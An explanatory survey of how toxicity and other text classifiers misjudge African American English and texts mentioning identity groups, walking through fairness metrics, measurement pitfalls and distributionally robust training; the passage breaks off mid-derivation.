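# Bias against underrepresented groups in text classifiers, and whether robustness methods repair it

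## What the classifiers do, whom they misjudge, and what robustness means

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as spam or not spam, English or another language, and abusive or harmless. Classifiers make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'. The best-documented cases concern toxicity classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of research using Perspective API, the most widely used toxicity classifier. They report that it too often flags African American English and writing by or about LGBTQ people as toxic, and that it misses much of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups.

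African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. Over 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Researchers usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that serves as the norm in most training data and tests.

Unequal error rates are a fairness problem. Many researchers also treat them as a problem of robustness, meaning steady performance when the population or the wording changes. Fairness and robustness overlap a good deal, but researchers disagree about whether improving one also improves the other.

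### From a comment to a decision

Most toxicity classifiers learn from labelled examples. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe a typical one that they built at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective. Human raters labelled 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Training then adjusted a neural network's weights until its outputs matched the raters' labels as closely as possible.

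Such a network gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to pick a threshold, and the software flags any comment that scores above it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a comment system called Talk, which has a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter who exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still exceeds it, the comment goes to a moderator's queue, and readers see it only if the moderator accepts it. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council list the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" with a score of 0.82, which would trigger the warning. "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46 and would pass, though a site with a lower threshold might well flag it.

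A classifier that flags texts scoring above a threshold can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A group can suffer over-flagging, where the FPR is raised for its harmless speech; under-protection, where the FNR is raised for harmful texts aimed at the group or written within it; or both.

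A small shift in scores can cause a large shift in errors because many texts score near the threshold. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that one text filter used to screen prompts for image generators wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in SAE and 32.37% of the same prompts in AAE, although the toxicity score rose by only 0.14. However, that filter flagged harmless prompts less often in Jamaican English than in SAE, and another filter missed more of the toxic content when it was in dialect.

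Perspective scores are also less informative than they look. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the comment is 70% as toxic as a comment can be. Researchers then choose a threshold, such as 0.7, for labelling comments toxic, often without reporting the choice.

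The effect of a biased score on people depends on how the score is used. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives high scores to any comment containing "gay". On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, the topic becomes hard to discuss. On a site where moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner. If that site publishes comments in batches, the bias may not harm any author.

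Moderation is the oldest of the main uses. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests giving commenters feedback, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter what they see. Jigsaw's Perspective service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, also from Jigsaw, sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

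Developers of language models also use toxicity classifiers to clean training data, scoring web text and dropping what the classifier flags. Errors at this stage are hard to notice later because the dropped text is absent from the training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that filtering with Perspective removes a disproportionate amount of AAE and LGBTQ-related writing and leaves models worse at understanding those communities. Toxicity filters may not be the only cause, or in every case the main one. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, compared slang terms' scores on the filters of one open training pipeline. How well the trained model handled a term correlated with the term's score on a separate text-quality filter, but not significantly with its toxicity score.

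The newest use of text classifiers is as guard models, which *GLiGuard* (2026) describes as checking user prompts and an AI system's responses against a safety policy, before or after the system generates its answer. Many guard models are themselves language models. Meta's Llama Guard 3, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes it, writes "safe" or "unsafe" and names the content categories that the text violates. Its visible output is a word instead of a number, but the cutoff between safe and unsafe still has to be chosen.

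*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four training-data filters and three guard models on sentences from the web. Four of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people; for Llama Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. These are not false-positive rates, because nobody had checked every sentence for harm. They also overstate how often the systems flag ordinary text, because at least one filter had already flagged every sentence in the pool. In a subset of 500 sentences, however, two human annotators would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged.

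### Whose text, and text about whom

Studies of bias in classifiers use "underrepresented groups" to mean at least three things: people who write in a certain dialect, people who belong to a certain demographic group, and people whom a text mentions. A method can help one of these groups and do nothing for another.

Dialect is a property of the writing. A tweet about the weather can be in AAE without naming any social group. Dialect also doesn't establish who wrote the tweet. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, point out that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. Many people switch between varieties from one message to the next.

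Researchers rarely know an author's demographic group, so Blodgett and colleagues inferred it from location. They took 59.2 million tweets that carried a location, used census figures to look up the racial make-up of the neighbourhood each came from, and fitted a statistical model linking neighbourhood to vocabulary. From this they drew one collection of 830,000 tweets by users whose language the model associated with African American areas, and another of 7.3 million "white-aligned" tweets. Many later studies of dialect bias use this dataset. Its labels mix dialect and demography, and Blodgett and colleagues called the census figures a rough proxy.

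The group a comment mentions is the easiest to identify, because it takes only a list of words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman", which researchers call identity terms. Because information about authors is so often missing, Dixon and colleagues define bias as better performance on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. The Jigsaw slides explicitly define subgroups by the identities in the text, not those of the author or recipient. So accuracy reported for the group "Black" may be accuracy on comments that mention Black people, whoever wrote them and in whatever dialect. A classifier could score well on such a benchmark and still flag AAE at twice the usual rate.

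*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) separates descriptive identity terms, such as "gay" or "female", from identity terms that may be offensive depending on who uses them and how. A classifier could ignore all the descriptive terms and lose little, but it would miss real abuse if it ignored the potentially offensive ones.

### Training for the average

The usual way to fit a classifier is to minimise its mean error over all training examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM); "average-loss training" says the same thing more plainly. "Loss" here is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. If the data contain several groups, the quantity that training minimises is

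$$R = \alpha_1 R_1 + \alpha_2 R_2 + \dots$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss on group $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is that group's share of the data. A group that supplies a tenth of the examples supplies a tenth of the weight. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the result representation disparity: a low loss overall and a high loss for some small group.

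Suppose a test set holds 9,000 texts from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority. A classifier gets 96% of the majority texts and 70% of the minority texts right. That is 8,640 plus 700 correct answers, for a respectable overall accuracy of 93.4%. The minority texts make up only a tenth of the test set but account for 300 of the 660 errors.

Suppose an engineer finds a change that raises minority accuracy from 70% to 85% but lowers majority accuracy by two points. The classifier now gets 150 more minority examples right and 180 more majority examples wrong. Overall accuracy drops to 93.1%, so anyone who selects models by overall accuracy would reject the change.

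Hashimoto and colleagues use a simpler example, in which a single number has to fit two groups, one at −1 and the other at +1. If nine-tenths of people are at −1 and the loss is squared distance, the best number is −0.8, which gives the majority a loss of 0.04 and the minority a loss of 3.24. If the loss is plain distance, the best number is exactly −1, and the minority's position has no influence. They also show how the imbalance can grow as badly served users leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the next model serves them worse. Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises loss on an unfavourable mix of examples instead of the average mix.

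These examples assume that no single model suits both the majority and the minority. It is less clear how often that holds for language. A large network can often fit both groups, at least on the training data, and then the minority's small weight may matter less than how few examples the network has to generalise from.

A classifier can also do well on average by using shortcuts. In the Wikipedia data, Dixon and colleagues found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall. If about one training comment in ten was toxic, as in their test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that raised its score whenever the word appeared would usually have been right. The trained classifier gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data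 but is not part of what the label means. The mistake lowers average performance only slightly, because harmless comments containing the word are rare, but it almost entirely affects the people who write them.

### Robustness to what?

A classifier is robust only to a particular kind of change. The kind most closely related to fairness is a change in the mix of groups. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models under realistic changes, treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, countries or demographic groups. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion. If the minority in the worked example grew from a tenth of the texts to half, accuracy would fall from 93.4% to 83% without any change in the classifier.

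Because the future mix of groups is unknown, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group the model serves worst. In the example it is 70%, and overall accuracy cannot fall below that however the proportions of the two groups change. For its toxicity dataset, *WILDS* applies this measure to comments that mention any of eight identities, including female, LGBTQ, Muslim and Black. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention any one of these identities. Because the groups are defined by who is mentioned, the score does not directly measure how well a model handles different dialects.

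Robustness to changed wording is a separate property. A classifier that has it should return the same answer when the words change but the meaning doesn't. A tester might swap one identity term for another, or rewrite an AAE sentence in SAE. Keeping the meaning fixed is difficult, and if a translation adds or loses an insult, a changed score isn't a classifier error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* pairs 17,479 AAE tweets with machine translations into SAE, and three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of 2,000.

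Engineers also test robustness to random noise, such as typos. Such noise is easy to simulate, but robustness to it is a poor guide to the other kinds of robustness. *WILDS* cautions that robustness to artificial changes need not carry over to real ones, although the evidence it cites comes mostly from images. Dialect spelling is another reason for doubt, because it is systematic. Blodgett and colleagues found that "iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as likely in the language their model associated with African American neighbourhoods as in the rest. Scrambling letters at random will almost never produce that spelling.

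### The first findings

The earliest evidence concerned part-of-speech taggers, which are simpler tools than toxicity classifiers and label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In 2015 Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard reported that taggers trained on old newspaper text were more accurate on text by older writers than on text by younger ones.

A year later Blodgett and colleagues tested language identifiers, which decide what language a text is in. A popular open-source identifier classed 13.2% of the AAE-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned tweets. Twitter's own identifier showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Almost all of these classifications were wrong. Of 300 supposedly non-English tweets that the researchers read, only three were unambiguously in another language. Analysts commonly discard non-English text before doing anything else, so these errors exclude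 the misclassified speakers from every later result.

The researchers also tested a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations in a sentence. It recovered 80.4% of the relations they had annotated in white-aligned tweets and 64.0% in AAE-aligned ones. The sample was only 100 tweets from each collection, but the gap was several times its margin of error, and a second parser did even worse. The language identifier was easy to repair. Combining it with the researchers' own model of demographic vocabulary raised the share of strongly AAE-aligned tweets it recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%.

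Toxicity has proved harder, partly because people agree more readily on what counts as English than on what counts as abuse. By 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues were tracing dialect bias to the human labels. Three views of the cause have since emerged. The first is that the training objective gives small groups little weight and lets a model rely on irrelevant words. The second is that the labels and data are at fault, so a better objective would only fit the same errors more closely. The third is that classifiers respond to wording when they should respond to what an utterance does, such as attacking someone, joking with a friend or reporting an insult. These views differ on whether making a classifier more robust also makes it treat groups more equally or only makes the inequality harder to see.

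## How unequal treatment is measured

Several metrics are used to judge whether a method has repaired a classifier. Some count errors at a chosen threshold. Others use no threshold and measure only whether toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. The choice matters because the same change to a classifier can improve one metric and worsen another.

### Error rates by group

The simplest measures start from four counts. For each group $g$, a tester takes comments with trusted labels and counts the harmless ones that the classifier flags ($FP_g$) and passes ($TN_g$), and the toxic ones that it flags ($TP_g$) and misses ($FN_g$). The group's two error rates are then

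$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}, \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_g = \frac{FN_g}{FN_g + TP_g}$$

A group's false positive rate is the share of its harmless comments that are flagged as toxic, and its false negative rate is the share of its toxic comments that are missed. Dividing the errors by all of the group's comments gives a different figure, which also depends on how many of them are toxic. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) trained several classifiers on about 720,000 comments from the now-closed platform Civil Comments. They report that both error rates were two to three times as high for comments that mention an identity. For one simple model, the false negative rate was 8% for these comments and 3% for the rest. But judging by its other scores, that model missed about half of all toxic comments, so the researchers probably divided by all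 comments. If so, most of the gap in false negatives would arise because comments that mention an identity were toxic about twice as often as the rest (14.9% against 6.8%). The gap in false positives, 3% against 1%, would remain, because most comments in both sets are harmless.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned the two rates into a standard of fairness that they call equalised odds. Writing $y=1$ for a toxic comment and $\hat y=1$ for a flagged one, the standard requires, for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

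$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid g=a,\, y) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid g=b,\, y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

This standard requires the groups to have the same FPR and FNR. A classifier that makes no mistakes always meets it, but could fail demographic parity, an older standard that requires a classifier to flag the same share of every group's comments, even if one group's comments are toxic more often.

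Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For someone posting a comment, the good outcome is not being flagged, so equal opportunity in moderation means an equal FPR. An equal FNR matters more to people attacked in toxic comments.

Few classifiers meet equalised odds exactly, so researchers report how far they fall short. Dixon and colleagues add up the distance between each identity term's rate and the overall rate:

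$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|$$

The false negative equality difference does the same with the FNR. Such a sum grows with the number of terms, so totals from different lists are not comparable. It also ignores the sign of each difference, so a term that the classifier flags too rarely adds as much as one it flags too often.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, use a ratio to the overall rate instead of a difference. Ratios and differences can give opposite results. When Reichert and colleagues retrained their simple model on rebalanced data, its false positive rates rose from 3% and 1% to 10% and 6%. The ratio between the two rates fell from 3 to 1.7, an apparent improvement, while the difference doubled from two percentage points to four.

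### The worst-served group

Worst-group accuracy, described earlier, keeps only the lowest result. In the toxicity dataset of *WILDS*, eight identities and two labels (harmless and toxic) make 16 cells, and the score is

$$\min_{g,\,y} \; P(\hat y = y \mid g,\, y)$$

Accuracy on a group's harmless comments is one minus its FPR, and accuracy on its toxic comments is one minus its FNR. The score is therefore one minus the largest of 16 error rates. Most comments are harmless, so without the split by label, a classifier that labeled every comment mentioning Muslims harmless could still look accurate on that group. In one example from *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), accuracy was lowest on harmless comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%, meaning the classifier flagged 56% of them.

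The cells overlap, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out. A comment about Muslim women counts under both "Muslim" and "female".

The lowest of several noisy estimates is also unstable. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used a language model as a toxicity classifier on the same data, with about 200 comments per cell. When they resampled the test set, the worst-scoring identity stayed the worst less than half the time. They also found that the 16-cell score mostly tracks how often the model answers "toxic", because it ignores accuracy lost in the other cells. They prefer to average each group's accuracy on harmless and toxic comments and then take the minimum, so that a loss on one label is subtracted from a gain on the other.

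### Ranking measures

Unlike these measures, ranking measures don't require a threshold. The most common is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the FPR at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold perfectly separates toxic comments from harmless ones, and random scores would give 0.5.

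A single AUC over all comments doesn't reveal which group suffers. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore compute three for each identity, by changing which comments go into the comparison. Their "background" is every comment that does not mention the identity. With $s$ for a score, $+$ for toxic and $-$ for harmless,

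$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = P(s_g^{+} > s_g^{-})$$
$$\text{BPSN AUC} = P(s_{\text{background}}^{+} > s_g^{-})$$
$$\text{BNSP AUC} = P(s_g^{+} > s_{\text{background}}^{-})$$

Subgroup AUC is computed only on comments that mention the identity, and a low value means that the classifier does poorly at separating the toxic ones from the harmless ones. BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC is low when harmless comments that mention the identity score higher than toxic comments that don't, which leads to false positives at many thresholds. BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) AUC is low when toxic comments that mention the identity score lower than harmless comments that don't, which leads to false negatives.

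Suppose four toxic comments without an identity term have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and four harmless comments with the term have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmless comment at 0.7 scores higher than the toxic ones at 0.6 and 0.5. The other 14 of the 16 toxic-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. If the toxic comments with the term all score 0.8 or more, the subgroup AUC is still 1, because the term raises scores but leaves the comments that contain it in the right order.

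An upward shift in scores can also be too small to show in any AUC. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues compare comments with the same label. Their negative average equality gap is one half minus the probability that a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment about the group. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means no shift on average. If harmless comments without the term score 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and they score higher in 3 of the 16 comparisons with harmless comments that contain it, the gap is 0.31. In one of the researchers' simulations, a small shift left the BPSN AUC at 0.99 but produced a gap of 0.42. Whether such a shift does harm depends on where a site sets its threshold.

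### Two early tests

Dixon and colleagues used the equality differences to test a repair. They first compared how often 51 identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Queer" appeared in 0.30% of toxic comments but 0.06% of all comments, and "homosexual" appeared in 0.8% of toxic comments but 0.2% of all comments. "Atheist" and "heterosexual" were not more common in toxic comments.

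For the skewed terms, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, assuming that encyclopedia text is harmless. Of the 1,000 passages they checked, 99.5% were harmless. They added enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the average for texts of similar length. They accounted for length because short comments were toxic more often. For comparison, they gave a control model 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

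The test set consisted of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am …" and "I hate all …". The false positive equality difference, which adds up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, fell from 74.13 to 52.94 after the repair and rose to 77.72 for the control. The false negative equality difference fell from 36.73 to 30.73 after the repair, while AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Each of the roughly 50 terms can add at most 1 to a single model's score, so the published sums probably pool the ten trained copies of each model. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and 11 points after it.

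The control is the most useful part of the experiment because it rules out the possibility that adding any text at all would have helped. But the repair was partial, and the test covered only terms the researchers had thought to list.

The same study introduced a ranking measure called pinned AUC, which mixes a group's comments with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and computes one AUC over the mixture. Its designers soon abandoned it. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay" without changing the classifier. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, wrongly suggesting that bias had fallen. The score changed because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, and the weights depend on how many toxic and harmless comments each group has. Subgroup, BPSN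 and BNSP AUC are three of those four, reported separately. A 2022 survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, still presented pinned AUC as a way to rank groups by bias.

Borkan and colleagues used the three new measures to compare the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had built using the rebalancing repair. On 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". An AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Subgroup AUC for both words was at least 0.98 in both versions, so the early model could tell toxic from harmless sentences containing the same word, but it scored all of them too high. The repair did not remove this shift, as the average equality gap for harmless sentences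 with "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, still close to the maximum.

Results were weaker on real comments. The researchers had people label 1.8 million Civil Comments posts for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities they mention. The sixth version did better for most identities on comments under 100 characters, but little changed across comments of all lengths. Even among the short comments, scores did not improve for those mentioning Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless training text.

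Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because December 2026 is Perspective API's last month of service. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Comparisons over time were already unreliable, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, and about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic. To keep some record of the service, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

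### Why the measures disagree

If an update multiplies every score in the worked example by 0.6, the comments stay in the same order, but many drop below the 0.45 threshold.

| Measure | Original scores | All scores × 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, comments with the term | 25% | 0% |
| FPR, comments without the term | 0% | 0% |
| FNR, comments with the term | 0% | 0% |
| FNR, comments without the term | 0% | 50% |
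| Worst-cell accuracy, comments with the term | 75% | 100% |
| BPSN AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC | 1 | 1 |

The update removes the bias as measured by FPR and worst-cell accuracy, but it doesn't change BPSN AUC. The classifier now flags fewer comments overall, and it misses half of the toxic comments that don't contain the term.

A ranking measure stays the same under any change in scores that keeps all comments in the same order, while a threshold measure usually changes. But raising the scores of only the comments with the term would lower the BPSN AUC and leave the subgroup AUC unchanged.

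The right measure depends on how the classifier is used. A site that hides every comment scoring above 0.45 should look at error rates at that threshold. If moderators work down a ranked list, ranking measures better reflect what commenters will experience.

The disagreement also appears in trained models. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, compared average-loss training with training that gives more weight to examples from rare groups. For comments that mention white people, reweighting raised the BPSN AUC from 0.780 to 0.884. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the gap in total error between these comments and those that mention no identity grew from 19.9 to 21.7 points. The test set has only 276 comments that mention white people, so the small increase could be noise, but the gap clearly did not shrink to match the better ranking.

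This can happen because the average score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, which helps the ranking, while the share of them scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The comments scoring above 0.9 are false positives at almost any threshold a site would choose.

Surana also measured calibration. A score is calibrated if about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for other values. Calibration error was higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no identity, and the gap grew from 7.7 to 23.2 points after reweighting.

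*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness in speech technology, notes that calibrating scores for every group conflicts with equalizing error rates across groups whenever the groups' base rates differ. To see why, suppose a classifier gives every comment a score of either 0.2 or 0.8, both scores are calibrated for both groups, and the threshold is 0.5.

Suppose that, for every group, 80% of comments that score 0.8 are toxic and 20% of those that score 0.2 are, and that a classifier flags only the comments that score 0.8. For a group that people often attack, 100 comments score 0.8 and 100 score 0.2. Half of the 200 are toxic, and both the FPR and the FNR are 20%. For a group that people seldom attack, 20 comments score 0.8 and 180 score 0.2. The classifier flags 4 of 148 harmless comments, an FPR of 2.7%, and misses 36 of 52 toxic ones, an FNR of 69%. Harmless comments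 about the first group are about seven times as likely to be flagged, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability of toxicity for both groups.

In Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues found that 28% of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, against 8% of all comments. With base rates this different, a calibrated but imperfect classifier would produce some over-flagging of harmless comments about gay people. This is no less of a burden on the people who write them, but a raised false positive rate (FPR) alone cannot establish that the classifier has misread a word.

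Changing the threshold for everyone may narrow one gap in error rates but widen another. In an experiment in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the threshold brought the FPR gap between groups close to zero while the FNR gap approached its maximum of one. Hardt and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each group, which can equalise one error rate but only works if the group is known. Software can feasibly detect an identity mentioned in the text, but it usually can't determine the author's race, and many people would object if it could.

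### Where the test text comes from

Researchers can compute any of these measures on any labelled text, and the text limits the conclusions as much as the formula does. Template sentences give the tester the most control because the wording is the same for every group and the correct label is usually obvious. A difference in the classifier's output between "I am gay" and "I am Canadian" can only come from the identity term. HateCheck, a later test suite, applies the same approach to sentences sorted by purpose, such as quoting abuse to condemn it. But few people write comments that resemble templates, so an FPR on templates does not predict the FPR in a comment section. Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs and larger differences between groups on real comments than on templates, although mostly the same groups had the worst results on both.

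Very short templates may not have a correct label. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, used sentences such as "They are terrible", which is harmless when it refers to computers but may be abusive when it refers to immigrants. They measured how strongly the classifier's internal representation of each kind of adjective raised its scores, instead of counting errors. The classifier's developer had trained it to do well on the three AUCs. With "they" as the subject, only negative adjectives raised the toxicity score. With some identity terms as the subject, neutral and even positive adjectives raised the scores for certain kinds of toxicity, which measures based on outcomes would not have exposed.

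Identity swaps change only the group named in a sentence and compare the classifier's scores. According to a guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, an early version of Perspective gave "I am a lesbian" a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" a score of 0.2. Swaps don't require toxicity labels, because two harmless sentences that differ only in the group should score about the same. Swaps also work on real comments, but mechanical ones are riskier there because a joke about a stereotype may make no sense about another group, and an insult may lose its force. In such cases, a difference in scores is weak evidence of bias. A classifier can also pass a swap test by being equally wrong about both groups.

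Swaps have no direct equivalent for dialect, because a dialect differs from the standard in grammar, spelling and vocabulary all at once. Testers therefore pair whole sentences, and they have three ways of producing the second version:

- Software can apply grammatical rules, for instance by dropping "is" from "she is running late". This shows which feature changes the score. It leaves out most spelling and slang, and the software may apply a rule where no speaker would.
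- A language model can translate real posts, as in the pairs of AAE tweets and SAE translations described earlier. These cover far more of the dialect, but speakers need to check that the translation has not changed the tone.
- Speakers can write both versions themselves. Their sentences are the most credible, and also the most expensive, so such test sets tend to be small. Someone asked to write in dialect for a test may also exaggerate it.

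When a text in Standard American English is paired with a version that differs only in dialect, a difference in scores is evidence that the classifier is responding to dialect rather than topic. Testers often report how many pairs get the same answer in both versions. A stricter count would include only pairs whose Standard American English version the classifier got right, because a classifier can also give the same answer by getting both versions wrong. Paired tests cannot measure how often errors affect real speakers, because that depends on what they write about and how many dialect features they use.

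Only real posts can show whether a classifier treats groups unequally in practice, but it is hard to know who wrote them. Group labels inferred from location, like those Blodgett and her colleagues produced for tweets, cover millions of posts but mislabel many writers, which usually makes a gap in scores between groups look smaller than it is. Self-reported labels identify the person more accurately, but they cover fewer people, the volunteers may not be typical of their group, and a Black volunteer may well write in Standard American English. With either kind of label, the groups may also differ in topic and in how much abuse they post, so a gap in scores could have causes other than dialect.

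Real posts also need toxicity labels, and Borkan and colleagues state that their measures depend on those labels being reliable. If raters mark harmless AAE posts as toxic, a classifier that flags those posts is scored as correct, and the measured FPR gap is too small. Reichert and colleagues avoided raters by taking 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity and assuming that all of them were harmless. This removes the raters' bias, but it tests the classifier on some of the most carefully worded posts on the platform.

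## The view that training for the worst-served group repairs the gap

According to the first view, the gap arises because training to minimise average loss gives small groups little weight. The proposed repair is to change what training minimises.

The argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose a classifier has an average loss of $R_g$ on each group $g$, and the comments it meets in use contain the groups in shares $q_g$. Its overall loss is then

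$$\sum_g q_g R_g \le \max_g R_g$$

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The two sides are equal when every comment comes from the worst-served group. An engineer who fears a change in the mix of groups and an engineer who wants no group to do badly should therefore minimise the same quantity, the right-hand side. As long as the groups change only in size, a guarantee for the worst mix is a guarantee for every group.

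The argument applies regardless of why a model does badly on a group. The model may have seen too few tweets in AAE, or it may have learned to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse. Either way, that group's loss is high, and training that minimizes the highest group loss has to lower it.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

A platform seldom knows which group a user belongs to, and it may not know which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore assume that groups are latent, meaning the engineer doesn't know who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. They aim to keep the highest group loss low, both now and after every round of retraining. They take the moral case from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair arrangement benefits the worst-off as much as possible, and they apply his principle to accuracy.

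Their model of retraining is simple. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of the group that stays, which falls as its loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals. Each round's users supply the data for the next model.

Under average-loss training, this process can turn a fair model into an unfair one. In the earlier example, with groups at −1 and +1 and squared distance as the loss, suppose the groups start at equal size. The best single number is 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. Each round, a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, where $R$ is that group's loss, and newcomers split equally between the groups replace the users who leave. If the +1 group then happens to reach 51% of the users, the next model moves to 0.02. That group's loss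 drops to 0.96, the other's rises to 1.04, and the larger group's share becomes 51.1%. Its lead grows by about a tenth every round.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the same thing with a classifier and two clusters of users of equal size. Average-loss training at first found a decision boundary that served both clusters well. On most runs, accuracy for one cluster began to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 of their illustrative example that cluster had almost vanished from the data. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

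DRO minimises the loss on the least favourable reweighting of the training data, within a limit. Write $P$ for the training data and $Q$ for a reweighted version, so that $dQ/dP$ is how many times as much an example counts in $Q$ as in $P$. The chi-square divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved, and the robust loss is the worst average loss within a distance $r$:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\tfrac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2\right], \qquad R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \max_{D(Q\|P)\,\le\, r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

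Here $\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ is its loss on one example $Z$. The divergence is 0 if no weights change, and 1 if half of the examples count double and the other half drop out. The "chi-square ball" is the set of all reweightings with divergence at most $r$.

Looking at one group alone is also a reweighting, in which its examples count for more and the rest for little or nothing. If the ball is large enough to contain that reweighting, the robust loss can't be lower than the group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues give this bound for a group with share $\alpha_k$:

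$$R_k(\theta) \le R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r_k), \qquad r_k = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_k}-1\right)^2$$

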